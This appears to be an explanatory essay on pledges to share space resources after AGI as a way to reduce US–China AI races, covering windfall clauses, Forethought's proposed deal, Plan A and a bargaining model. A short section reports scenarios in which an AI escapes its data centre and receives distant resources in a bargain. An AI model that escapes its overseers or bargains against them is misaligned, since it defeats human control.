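# Pledges to share the cosmic endowment as a way to defuse AI development races

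## AI races, the cosmic endowment and what a sharing pledge promises

In a sharing pledge, rivals still competing to build the most powerful artificial intelligence promise that whoever wins will give the others a stated share of the resources that winning makes available. Nearly all of those resources lie in space. Researchers who propose these pledges hope that a guaranteed share of such vast resources would make losing tolerable and weaken the case for doing whatever it takes to win.

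Suppose that the United States and China each think they have an even chance of pulling so far ahead in AI that the other could no longer resist. Without an agreement, one will end up with almost everything and the other with almost nothing. So each promises the other a fixed part of space beyond Earth. If the United States wins, China still gets its galaxies, and vice versa. The two governments also install automated systems to monitor and enforce the split. This example comes from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

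The two powers can both gain from a sharing deal while neither knows who will win, much as a homeowner and an insurer can do business only before lightning strikes the house. Once one power has won, it has little selfish reason to hand anything over.

### Why there is a race, and why safety suffers

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states hurry to build the most powerful AI first, often giving up some safety to do so. The US government openly adopted the word in July 2025, when it published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". Some critics object that the word implies that innovation is zero-sum, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. *Beyond the Space Race*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, is an example of this criticism.

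That complaint has force for ordinary technologies, but the people who propose sharing pledges have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The number and skill of human researchers currently limit how fast technology advances. If AI systems could do the research, including the research that makes better AI, that limit would loosen quickly. Researchers call this feedback, in which AI improves AI, an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, estimates that AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after it matches human effort, which now grows by less than 5% a year. It concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade.

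At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead amounts to five years of ordinary progress, in weapons as well as everything else. One party might therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals and take whatever resources it wants. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would give anyone such a lead. The two-power case assumes that it would. If that assumption is wrong, losing the race is less frightening and there is less for a pledge to insure against.

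Races damage safety because caution takes time. A careful developer holds back a new system while testing it and trying to find out whether it pursues the intended goals. A rival can use that time to catch up. The countries most willing to take shortcuts may therefore pull ahead, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, and the more conscientious ones may then lower their standards to keep up.

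The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies the comparison to slowing AI down, noting that if the United States went slowly, China could go fast and try to leap ahead before anyone noticed. But the essay also argues that spying would probably reveal a sudden acceleration, so the two countries would in effect be playing a repeated game, in which cooperation is easier. Leaders who are already on top also have little wish to gamble on a new world order.

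A sharing pledge reduces what a party gains by winning an AI race, without directly limiting how fast it develops AI. If the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing, a shortcut that raises a party's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 1% of the total to it, assuming it values resources in proportion to their amount. If both sides bind themselves to hand over a fifth of what they win, the winner keeps 80%, the loser receives 20%, and the same shortcut is worth only 0.6%. In formal models of race safety, whether racers would become more careful also depends on factors other than the size of the prize.

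### How large the cosmic endowment is

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The nearest large part of it is sunlight. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, more than thirty trillion times the roughly 12 trillion watts that humanity now controls, according to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Earth catches only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Even a country that covered the whole planet with solar panels would have access to only a tiny fraction of the power available to a country with collectors in space.

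Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which Ord puts at 16.5 billion light years. Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe lie within that limit, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An equal split among the eight billion people alive would give each person roughly two and a half galaxies. Galaxies vary enormously in size, so stars are a better measure. Each person's share would be between 125 billion and 12 trillion stars, or from half to about fifty times as many as the Milky Way contains.

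Other counts are lower. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes launched from the solar system could reach 4.1 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light and 116 million at half the speed of light. Its counts are lower because it includes only bright galaxies and assumes that probes coast, which makes them lose speed as space expands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a figure of about 10 billion. The choice among these estimates makes little difference to a bargain between two powers, since an equal split of even the lowest would give each side 58 million galaxies.

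There are more serious doubts about how much of this anyone could use. Ord treats his totals as upper bounds. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be impossible. His limits also depend on the standard model of cosmology, which he says is not settled, and he sets aside the possibility that other civilisations already occupy some of the territory.

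The value of a pledge also depends on how much of the universe it covers. The web essay *If the stars were given out today* divides the stars in proportion to people's present wealth, which is a harsh rule for the poor. If the division covers the whole reachable universe, people who own less than $10,000 still receive the equivalent of about 3% of the Milky Way each on average. If it covers only the Milky Way, they average about a sixth of a star. A pledge limited to our own galaxy is therefore a far smaller gift, though it would still be worth far more than anything a government has ever given away.

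### Near resources and distant ones

Resources inside the solar system could become usable within decades, and they could decide who holds power on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg sketch a plan in which automated machines start mining Mercury with power from one square kilometre of solar panels. The machines turn the ore into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam energy back to speed up the mining. If each batch takes five years to process and place, the machines dismantle the planet in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

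The swarm of collectors could then power the launch of probes to every galaxy in range. If each probe carried a 30-gram payload, a self-copying machine that builds everything else on arrival, the launch would need at most six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-ton payload, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, it would need between about 750 and 11,400 years of that output. The scheme assumes that people will eventually be able to automate any task they can perform, and it is meant to show what is possible, not to predict when it will happen.

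A country that got to this energy first could outgrow all the others without fighting, and so make a temporary lead permanent, which is why Forethought treats space law as a matter of security. The size of this danger is disputed. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* leaves open whether the contest for space is winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of the world's output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it isn't, space would let a dominant country lock in its position but would not make a country dominant. A commenter on the essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that growth on Earth alone would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

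Distant resources make up nearly all of the cosmic endowment but are useless in any contest on Earth. Probes travelling at close to the speed of light would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but reaching half of the galaxies within range would take 30 billion years even at light speed. Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach for every year of delay, which is one part in five billion of the total. A delay of ten million years would lose 0.2%. He concludes that waiting a year would be worth it if it improved the chance of reaching the launch safely by even one part in five billion. So a government that wants the galaxies for their own sake has no physical reason to rush, only the fear that somebody else will take them all.

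Because of this difference, a winner can hand over half of the distant galaxies without giving up anything it needs for its own defence, whereas handing over half of the Sun's energy equips a rival. But a loser that holds only a claim on distant galaxies, and has no power base near home, cannot collect its share on its own.

### What more is worth

The appeal of a share depends on how its owner values having more. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of resources is worth less to its owner than the one before, as a tenth winter coat is worth less than the first. Most people's wish for comfort and security follows this pattern. Economists often model it by treating every tenfold increase as equally valuable, so that going from one galaxy to ten is as big an improvement as going from a billion to ten billion.

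Someone with linear values considers twice the resources twice as good, however much they already have. For example, a donor who wants as many children as possible to be vaccinated never reaches a point where more money stops mattering, because the millionth dose protects a child as well as the first one did. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible may value additional stars in the same way.

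Suppose a party must choose between a certain 20% of everything and a 20% chance of the whole, with nothing otherwise. A party with diminishing returns prefers the certain share, and would accept a good deal less than 20% to avoid the gamble. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on that preference when it argues that the United States and China could in principle both agree to bind themselves. A party with linear values is indifferent between the two options, and would prefer the gamble to a certain 19%. It might still sign a pledge, for instance if it thought that racing risked a catastrophe that would leave nobody with anything, but it gains nothing from avoiding the gamble itself.

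### One-sided pledges, treaties and windfall clauses

The simplest kind of pledge is one-sided. A government announces that if it wins the race it will share the benefits, and asks for nothing in return. Forethought suggests that the United States could commit to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that they would feel less need to race. A one-sided pledge requires no negotiations, but it gives the government that makes it no protection if it loses.

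Under a mutual treaty, as in the opening case, each party gives something up if it wins and receives something if it loses. Only this form insures both sides. The parties need not keep racing under it. In another version Forethought describes, China would let the United States alone manage the intelligence explosion in exchange for a guaranteed share of power and benefits, and inspectors would track computer chips and AI researchers to check that both sides complied. Forethought judges a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie to be much better for the United States than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

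A windfall clause is a company's advance commitment to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The beneficiaries could be the public at large rather than competitors. The clause is triggered by profits, regardless of who wins the race, and it shares only money, so it would cover space resources only to the extent that the company profited from them.

People who accept these definitions and figures can still disagree about whether such a promise is worth making. A state that wants safety and comfort might give away ten billion galaxies without missing them, but a party with linear values would be giving up half of what it cares about. Sharing might not slow the race if the racers fear domination more than poverty, or simply want to be first. The pledge also faces a commitment problem. By the time it falls due, the winner will gain by breaking it and there may be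 nobody left who can stop it, so the losing side may not believe it.

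## The proposals and their terms, from 2004 to 2026

The oldest proposal avoids the problem of broken promises by building the sharing into the AI itself. Later ones would have companies give away profits or governments divide space. The proposals differ in who must share, how large the shares are, when the duty begins and who enforces it. A rival deciding whether to keep racing would have reason to care about all these terms.

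### An equal say in the first superintelligence

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed a goal for programmers to give a superintelligence that nobody could overrule afterwards. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished they were, and it would act only where those wishes agreed.

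One of his reasons for this design was to avoid giving living people a motive to fight over the first AI. The programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's, so a government that seized the project, or finished first with the same design, would gain no extra influence. Under this plan, people share a say in the AI's decisions, including those about space, but nobody receives a fixed number of galaxies. The duty falls on the programmers and takes effect when they switch the AI on. The AI then carries it out, so the winner could not back out later.

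Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the point about conflict in *Superintelligence* (2014), noting that Yudkowsky's plan lets opposed groups each hope for complete victory. A member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association could both support the plan, since each may expect better-informed people to adopt their view.

A strong country would find an equal say hard to accept, though. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and produces about a quarter of its output. If the US government thought it had an even chance of winning, it would be giving up that chance for 4% of the influence. It would also have to trust a foreign team to write the promised code.

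Bostrom's own rule, which he calls the common good principle, is looser. Under it, developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. He hoped that researchers and companies would first adopt the principle as a voluntary moral commitment, early enough for it to become an established norm before anyone was close to winning, and that governments could later write it into law and treaties. The principle does not specify shares or an enforcer. It bears on racing through collaboration, which Bostrom thought would give projects less reason to hurry, let them spend more on safety and share ideas about how to control a superintelligence, and make them less likely to attack one another.

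### Profits above a ceiling

Bostrom also sketched a version with numbers, which is the origin of the windfall clause. A company would let its shareholders keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute everything above it to humanity, for instance in equal shares. He thought signing would cost companies almost nothing, because hardly any of them expect to reach the ceiling.

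He then applied the idea to states. Governments could agree that if one country's output ever exceeded, say, 90% of the world total, that country would distribute the excess evenly to all. This would give the loser of a race little protection. Suppose the United States produced 99% of world output and divided the nine percentage points above the limit equally among everyone on Earth. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive roughly 1.5% of world output, compared with the 17% or so it produces now.

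Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, then working with Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, developed the company version into a detailed contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They measure profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

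With a world economy of $100 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion would pay nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the remaining trillion, or about a tenth of its profits in total. Even a company that earned a fifth of world product would give away only about a third. Companies just above the first threshold would owe very little. The oil company Saudi Aramco, which earned about $161 billion in 2022, would have owed about $600 million.

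The money would go to humanity broadly, with particular attention to people the technology harms, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of American companies could lawfully sign such a clause and that courts could enforce it like other contracts. Slowing a race is not among the clause's main aims, and its terms would do little to slow one, because a company that signs still keeps at least half of every extra dollar it earns by winning.

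Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes share ownership instead of donations. One or more companies would develop AGI within a framework defined by a government, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. Stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would make those shares safer to hold. Governments could add international agreements to the extent feasible. In principle, a country that expected to lose the race could insure itself by buying shares. Its stake would depend on how much its people could afford to invest, and on whether the host government respected foreign shareholders' rights once the shares became valuable.

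*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, gives a different reason for sharing. It argues that everyone alive when superintelligence is built should get some share of the benefits, as compensation for being exposed to its dangers. It also calls for magnanimity. If a wish would take only a minute fraction of society's resources to satisfy, and people object only to using those resources, society should satisfy it, as with a basic income for every person.

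On this view people earn their share by bearing the risk, so Bolivia's citizens have the same kind of claim as China's. The three authors set directions for policy but don't specify the size of the shares, the starting date or the means of enforcement. They say good policy should prevent coordination failures, including races that sacrifice safety. But only countries that could win a race need an inducement to drop out, and a minute fraction of the total may not satisfy them.

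### A fixed division between two powers

Those plans would apply to space only indirectly, through an AI's decisions or a company's profits. By 2024, the division of space after AGI had become a conference topic. That September, Jonas Vollmer gave a talk called *Post AGI Space Governance* at a workshop held by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, at a space centre near San Francisco.

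In March 2026 Forethought outlined a deal between the United States and China that is a much more direct offer to the loser of a race. In its example, each power starts with 10 units of resources. If they sign nothing, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with one, but if they agree to an even split, each gets 5,000. A power with better odds of winning could hold out for more than half. Forethought assumes that both governments dislike gambling with their future and agree on the odds.

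Because the two shares add up to the whole endowment, the 6.5 billion or so people who live in neither country get nothing unless one of the two powers gives them part of its share. Forethought focuses on the two powers because the stakes are highest there, and says the same reasoning could apply to companies, coalitions and other states.

Both governments would have to sign before the intelligence explosion or early in it. The enforcement method would determine when they start to share, and Forethought describes several methods they could combine.

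In the first, the two powers agree to grow in proportion, so that neither ever wins and the balance between them stays roughly where it was when they signed. If one grows too fast or starts grabbing extra resources, the other retaliates. This duty begins at once and never ends, and neither government has to hand over half of a universe it already controls. For this to work, each side must be able to see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on a similar arrangement, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less to gain by cheating.

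A second method uses AI to bind each government to its commitments. A country could authorize AI systems to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer benefits the country. It could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal, and let the other side inspect those systems. The Soviet Union built a cruder system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Unlike Dead Hand, an AI system could respond to a small violation with a small punishment.

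The two powers could also create an enforcer together. Forethought describes an impartial military force, strong enough to deter either side, under the control of AI systems that both have designed. A milder form would gradually merge some of the two governments' functions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency. Forethought cites a related proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025), under which the major powers would develop frontier AI jointly and so would no longer be racing each other.

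Governments unwilling to accept all these terms could sign a narrower agreement that covers only certain kinds of resources, or those likely to be useful within about 20 years, and promise to negotiate the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 included a provision for review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. But a deadline can restart the race, because two powers that know their agreement is about to expire may hurry to build the strongest possible position for the next round of talks. The original deal could then collapse before it ends.

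Forethought is unsure whether a deal of this size could hold, but is more hopeful than not. It calls agreements between major powers the most promising of the early deals it considers and the hardest to bring about.

The terms would also depend on what each side could take without a deal. In the Forethought podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. If it could, the United States would have a reason to ask for more than half, even with a smaller economy than China's.

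### From national shares to personal ones

A deal between governments does not determine what each citizen would receive. If the United States and China each obtained 10 billion galaxies and divided them equally among their citizens, each American would get about 29 and each Chinese citizen about seven.

Forethought considers three ways a government could allocate future resources. It could auction them, as the United States auctions radio frequencies, in which case someone with twice as much money could buy twice as many stars. It could give every citizen the same number of tradable "star credits", each representing a fraction of the national holding. Or it could forbid trade and have a public body manage the resources for everyone, so that individuals would have votes but no property.

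Under an auction, whoever gets rich during the AI boom would also get the galaxies, which gives employees and investors in AI companies another reason to race. Equal credits would weaken that reason, but only until people start to sell them.

Forethought therefore suggests guardrails for early deals between individuals. Society could require people to show that they understand what they are signing away, and could cap the amount anyone may commit, for instance at 10% of their eventual claim. People could also add a clause that cancels the deal if a later, wiser AI judges that they made it foolishly. Forethought points to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets.

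### Claims to galaxies in Plan A

The most detailed design for dividing space among individuals appears in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors, forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, present the new scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a forecast. Plan A would end the race by means other than dividing space. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, impose joint controls on computer chips and hold back superintelligence until 2040.

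In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains what each party gets. China accepts because it shares American fears about losing control, and because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. China and the United States raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these generate. Alexander calls this last part a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI on its own.

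In the scenario, sharing on Earth thus begins long before anyone divides the stars. There is also a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The United States and China watch each other's growth. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

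The scenario leaves space until last. Around 2040, once governments are very certain that the AIs share human goals, they give the AIs final control over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows, and then delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate what the scenario calls a cosmic treaty. The team moved these terms out of the main text and into an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement because, according to Alexander, they worried that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

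*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical but otherwise admiring post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the scenario's main terms. People receive claims to resources in space and may exchange them for assets on Earth. Rich people buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before AGI carries over into permanent property in space. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it acknowledges is somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Under one plan in the epilogue, 10% of the resources would go to people who behaved altruistically. Whatever people do with their claims, they must respect certain universal rights, under rules that include bans on slavery and torture.

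By Ord's count of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, a first release of 10% would contain 2 billion, or one galaxy for every four people alive. The later releases protect those who sell too early and leave most of the decision to people who will know far more. But galaxies become unreachable during the wait. If each interval were ten times as long as the one before, the ninth release would come after a billion years. At the rate of three galaxies lost per year, roughly 15% of the total would be unreachable by then, unless probes had set off before anyone knew who would own their destinations.

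How much people would trade is uncertain. One reader of the scenario doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell something so valuable. The Russian vouchers suggest that many would sell, but their owners were poor and needed cash, whereas the owners of galaxies in Plan A would already have an enormous income.

The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, everyone will spend the intelligence explosion jockeying for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that tradable claims create the same temptation, because money made before AGI would buy galaxies afterwards. This objection is fair for individuals and companies, but the danger is smaller for the two governments, since they have spent a decade keeping each other in check by the time they negotiate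 about space.

The critic offers two other designs. In the first, nobody could sell their share, pledge it as collateral or lease it for a thousand years, much as Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. In the second, society would now allocate only what lies within 1,000 light years, and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. The first shell holds very roughly ten million stars, about one for every 800 people, so nearly all of the endowment would remain unallocated. But the reachable universe extends 16.5 billion light years, so allocating all of it would take more than 16 million rounds, and a government would learn very little in advance about what it would get for not racing.

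In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader asked why the delegates did not have their assistants solve moral philosophy before negotiating. One of the scenario's authors replied that letting the AIs work out such questions was basically the right approach. The epilogue gives specific terms because the team wanted to show what a solution might look like. Its percentages are therefore illustrations, and nobody proposes writing them into a treaty today.

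### Who guards the borders

Property in distant galaxies needs protection from neighbours. If one colony seized another's galaxy, others might not hear of it for millions of years, and by then punishment would take a long time and many resources. One remedy in the Space Governance Supplement is to put a superintelligent guard on every probe sent to another star.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea of putting a guard on each probe sent to found a colony. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which protects people and their property and does little else. Each guard would stay stronger than anyone in its colony. It would stop the colonists from taking resources that belong to others, causing suffering on an astronomical scale or endangering the rest of the universe. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a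 copy of the guard on board.

The guard could also enforce contracts between distant owners, and it would apply rules against a second kind of race, in which rival settlers might burn up whole stars to push their probes a little closer to the speed of light. Forethought would consider delaying the first launches to leave time for choosing the rules well.

Any mistake in the rules might become permanent, and a bug shared by all the guards could threaten every settlement at once. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow code.

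Another essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes setting up the guard first, as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China to head off an all-out race to superintelligence (ASI). The plan assumes that developers have already mostly worked out how to build AI that people can trust. Rivals who lack that knowledge could not safely hand enforcement to an AI, and they are also the ones most endangered by a hasty race.

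### A bargain with an AI

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a settlement gives resources deep in space to a rival AI with its own goals, and no state gains a share for its citizens. Distant resources suit such a bargain because an AI that does not age may not mind waiting for them. Plan A has a smaller provision of the same kind, under which people should be prepared to trade with an AI that escapes from its data centre and not simply treat it as an enemy.

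Such offers are meant to make an AI less inclined to fight its makers. They do not reassure a government that fears losing to another government, so the comparison below leaves them out.

### The terms compared

| Proposal | Who takes on the duty | What they share | When the duty begins | Who enforces it | Expected effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | Programmers of the first superintelligence | An equal say for every person | When they switch the AI on | The AI itself | Nobody gains influence by winning |
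| Common good principle (2014) | All developers, later governments | Benefits, in no stated proportions | At once, as a moral norm | Nobody at first, later the law | Collaboration reduces haste |
| Windfall clause (2020) | Companies that sign | Up to half of each extra dollar of profit | When profits pass 0.1% of world product | Courts | Not a main aim |
| *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) | Policymakers in general | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk | Left open | Left open | One of several failures to prevent |
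| US–China deal (March 2026) | Two governments | Fixed shares, for example half each | Before either knows who will win | Retaliation, AI systems or a joint force | The loser no longer loses everything |
| Plan A's claims to galaxies (July 2026) | Governments, through a treaty | Tradable claims for individuals, perhaps in stages of 10%, with 10% for altruists | After superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Possibly an AI on every probe | A separate agreement has already ended the race |

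## The case for dividing future resources before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that deals between rivals should not wait for superintelligence, because they work only while nobody knows who will end up in charge. This applies to dividing the universe, even though a superintelligence might give governments better advice on how to do it than anything diplomats can draft today. The paper accepts waiting for many other problems, such as the search for new drugs, where AI would soon far surpass whatever people had achieved beforehand.

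If two rival countries both have diminishing returns to resources, the one with a 20% chance of winning everything would rather have a guaranteed 20%, and the other would rather have a guaranteed 80% than an 80% chance of everything. These shares add up to 100%, so both countries can have the guarantee they prefer.

The offer to share future resources disappears once one competitor has won the race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same pattern within countries. Today, almost every American might agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer which people could use AI to seize control, those people will resist any rule that stands in their way.

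The argument predates the current AI race. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagined groups with opposed values competing to build the first AGI, whose owner could then impose its values on everything within reach. He drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who studied why wars happen and argued that two states that know each other's strength should always prefer a settlement to a fight, on terms that roughly reflect each side's chance of winning.

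Tomasik gives the example of a person who wants only one immortal copy of herself from the universe. Suppose she has a one-in-a-million chance of winning control of the universe. Almost any compromise would have room for her copy, so agreeing to one raises her chance of getting it to the chance that the compromise holds. Tomasik adds that one cautious party is enough to make a deal worthwhile, just as an insurer profits from a homeowner's policy even though it would barely notice the loss of one house.

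### Putting a price on the gamble

Forethought turned this reasoning into a small model in March 2026. As in the previous section's example, the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both governments care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so the model defines utility, or how good an outcome is for a government, as the base-10 logarithm of its resources. One unit has a utility of 0, 100 units a utility of 2, and 10,000 units a utility of 4.

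Call the chance that the United States wins *p*. Without a deal, its expected utility is *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or 4*p*. China's is 4(1 − *p*). To find out what these gambles are worth, Forethought calculates each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the government values exactly as much as the gamble. It is the number of units whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility:

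- United States: 10⁴ᵖ units
- China: 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ units

At even odds both come to 10², or 100 units. That is a very low price for a gamble that yields about 5,000 units on average. It is so low because, on a logarithmic scale, falling from 100 units to 1 is as bad as rising from 100 to 10,000 is good. Each government would therefore accept any guarantee above 100 units, and the two guarantees together use up only 200 of the 10,000 available. The remaining 9,800 are the surplus from the deal, which the governments can divide however they like. In general:

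Surplus = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Chance that the United States wins | Its certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus from a deal | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 84.1% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

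In the row for 0.80, China values its 20% chance of winning at 6.3 units, while a sure 20% would give it 2,000, more than 300 times as much. The United States would also gain, even though it is the favourite. It values its gamble at 1,585 units and would receive 8,000, about five times as much.

The United States would accept an even split as long as 10⁴ᵖ is no more than 5,000, which holds for any *p* up to about 92%. By symmetry, China would accept one as long as *p* is at least about 8%. Outside that range the two can still agree, but only on an unequal split. At a *p* of 99%, the United States would insist on at least 91% of the resources, while China would settle for about 0.01%. By Ord's count of reachable galaxies, that share would still contain about two million of them.

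At even odds, both governments would be better off with any division from 1:99 to 99:1 than with racing, so they need a way to choose one. Each could take its certainty equivalent and half the surplus. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, that would give it 5,789 units and China 4,211. Tomasik instead uses the mathematician John Nash's rule, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. With Forethought's numbers, Nash's rule gives the United States about 7,850 units at 80% odds and about 8,850 at 90%. Those shares nearly match its chances of winning, as in Fearon's account of war.

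Both rules favour stronger parties. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with common ideas of fairness and democracy, but thinks it is unavoidable because a powerful party that gets too little will go back to fighting.

### What it costs to wait

Forethought argues that governments should want to settle now, even though one that is ahead might expect its position to improve and one that is behind might hope for better luck.

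If the two governments knew that next month's news would raise America's odds of winning, they would have raised their estimate already. The average of their possible future estimates must therefore equal today's estimate, a property that makes the estimate a martingale. The surplus peaks at even odds and falls ever more steeply as one side approaches certain victory, so a move away from even odds destroys more surplus than an equal move towards them creates. As news pushes the odds one way or the other, the surplus will shrink on average.

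For example, suppose the United States today has an 80% chance of winning, and next month's news is equally likely to change that to 70% or 90%. The surplus is 8,409 units now. It would be 9,353 at 70% and 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685, so waiting a month cuts the expected surplus by 724 units.

The weaker side, here China, wants to sign early, while the stronger side has a reason to stall. If they always split the surplus in half, the United States could sign for 5,789 units today or wait and sign for either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. By waiting, it gains 359 units on average and China loses 359. Good news for the United States would raise the value of its gamble from 1,585 units to 3,981, whereas bad news would lower it only to 631. China's gamble is worth less than 16 units either way, so good news would barely strengthen its threat to walk away.

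China can remove that reason by offering better terms. Forethought appeals to the Coase theorem, the result in economics that parties who can bargain freely will reach an arrangement that leaves no joint gain unused. In Forethought's account, the better terms come out of the surplus that delay would destroy.

The conclusion holds up, but the saving is much smaller than 724 units. The governments divide the same 10,000 units whenever they sign, so most of the lost surplus becomes a stronger bargaining position for the favourite. Delay hurts both because it makes their shares uncertain. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of 5,308 or 6,989 units is worth a guaranteed 6,091 to the United States, and China's even chance of the remainder is worth a guaranteed 3,759. Any deal today that gives each government more than its guaranteed amount is better for both than waiting. The two amounts total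 9,850, so early agreement saves about 150 units. China could secure such a deal by giving up roughly 300 to 450 of the 4,211 units it would otherwise receive.

A month's delay therefore does little harm in this example, but waiting until the contest is nearly over is dangerous. Starting from even odds, each side can have 5,000 units by agreeing today. The prospect of a deal made once one side is a 90% favourite is worth about 4,600 units to each now. That falls to about 2,050 if they wait until one is a 99% favourite, and to 100 if they wait until one has won. The governments thus have some time to negotiate carefully, but they lose heavily if they misjudge how close the end is. That mistake would be easy to make during an intelligence explosion, when months bring years of progress.

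Whether the weaker side is more impatient also depends on how the two divide the surplus. Under Nash's rule, each side's share roughly matches its odds of winning, so neither government expects to gain by stalling. Both would then prefer to sign at once, and China would not need to offer extra.

### What the model takes for granted

The case depends heavily on the assumption that the value of resources rises with the logarithm of their amount. A government that values resources in proportion to their amount would see no surplus from dividing them. Several other assumptions also matter, and not all of them favour the advocates.

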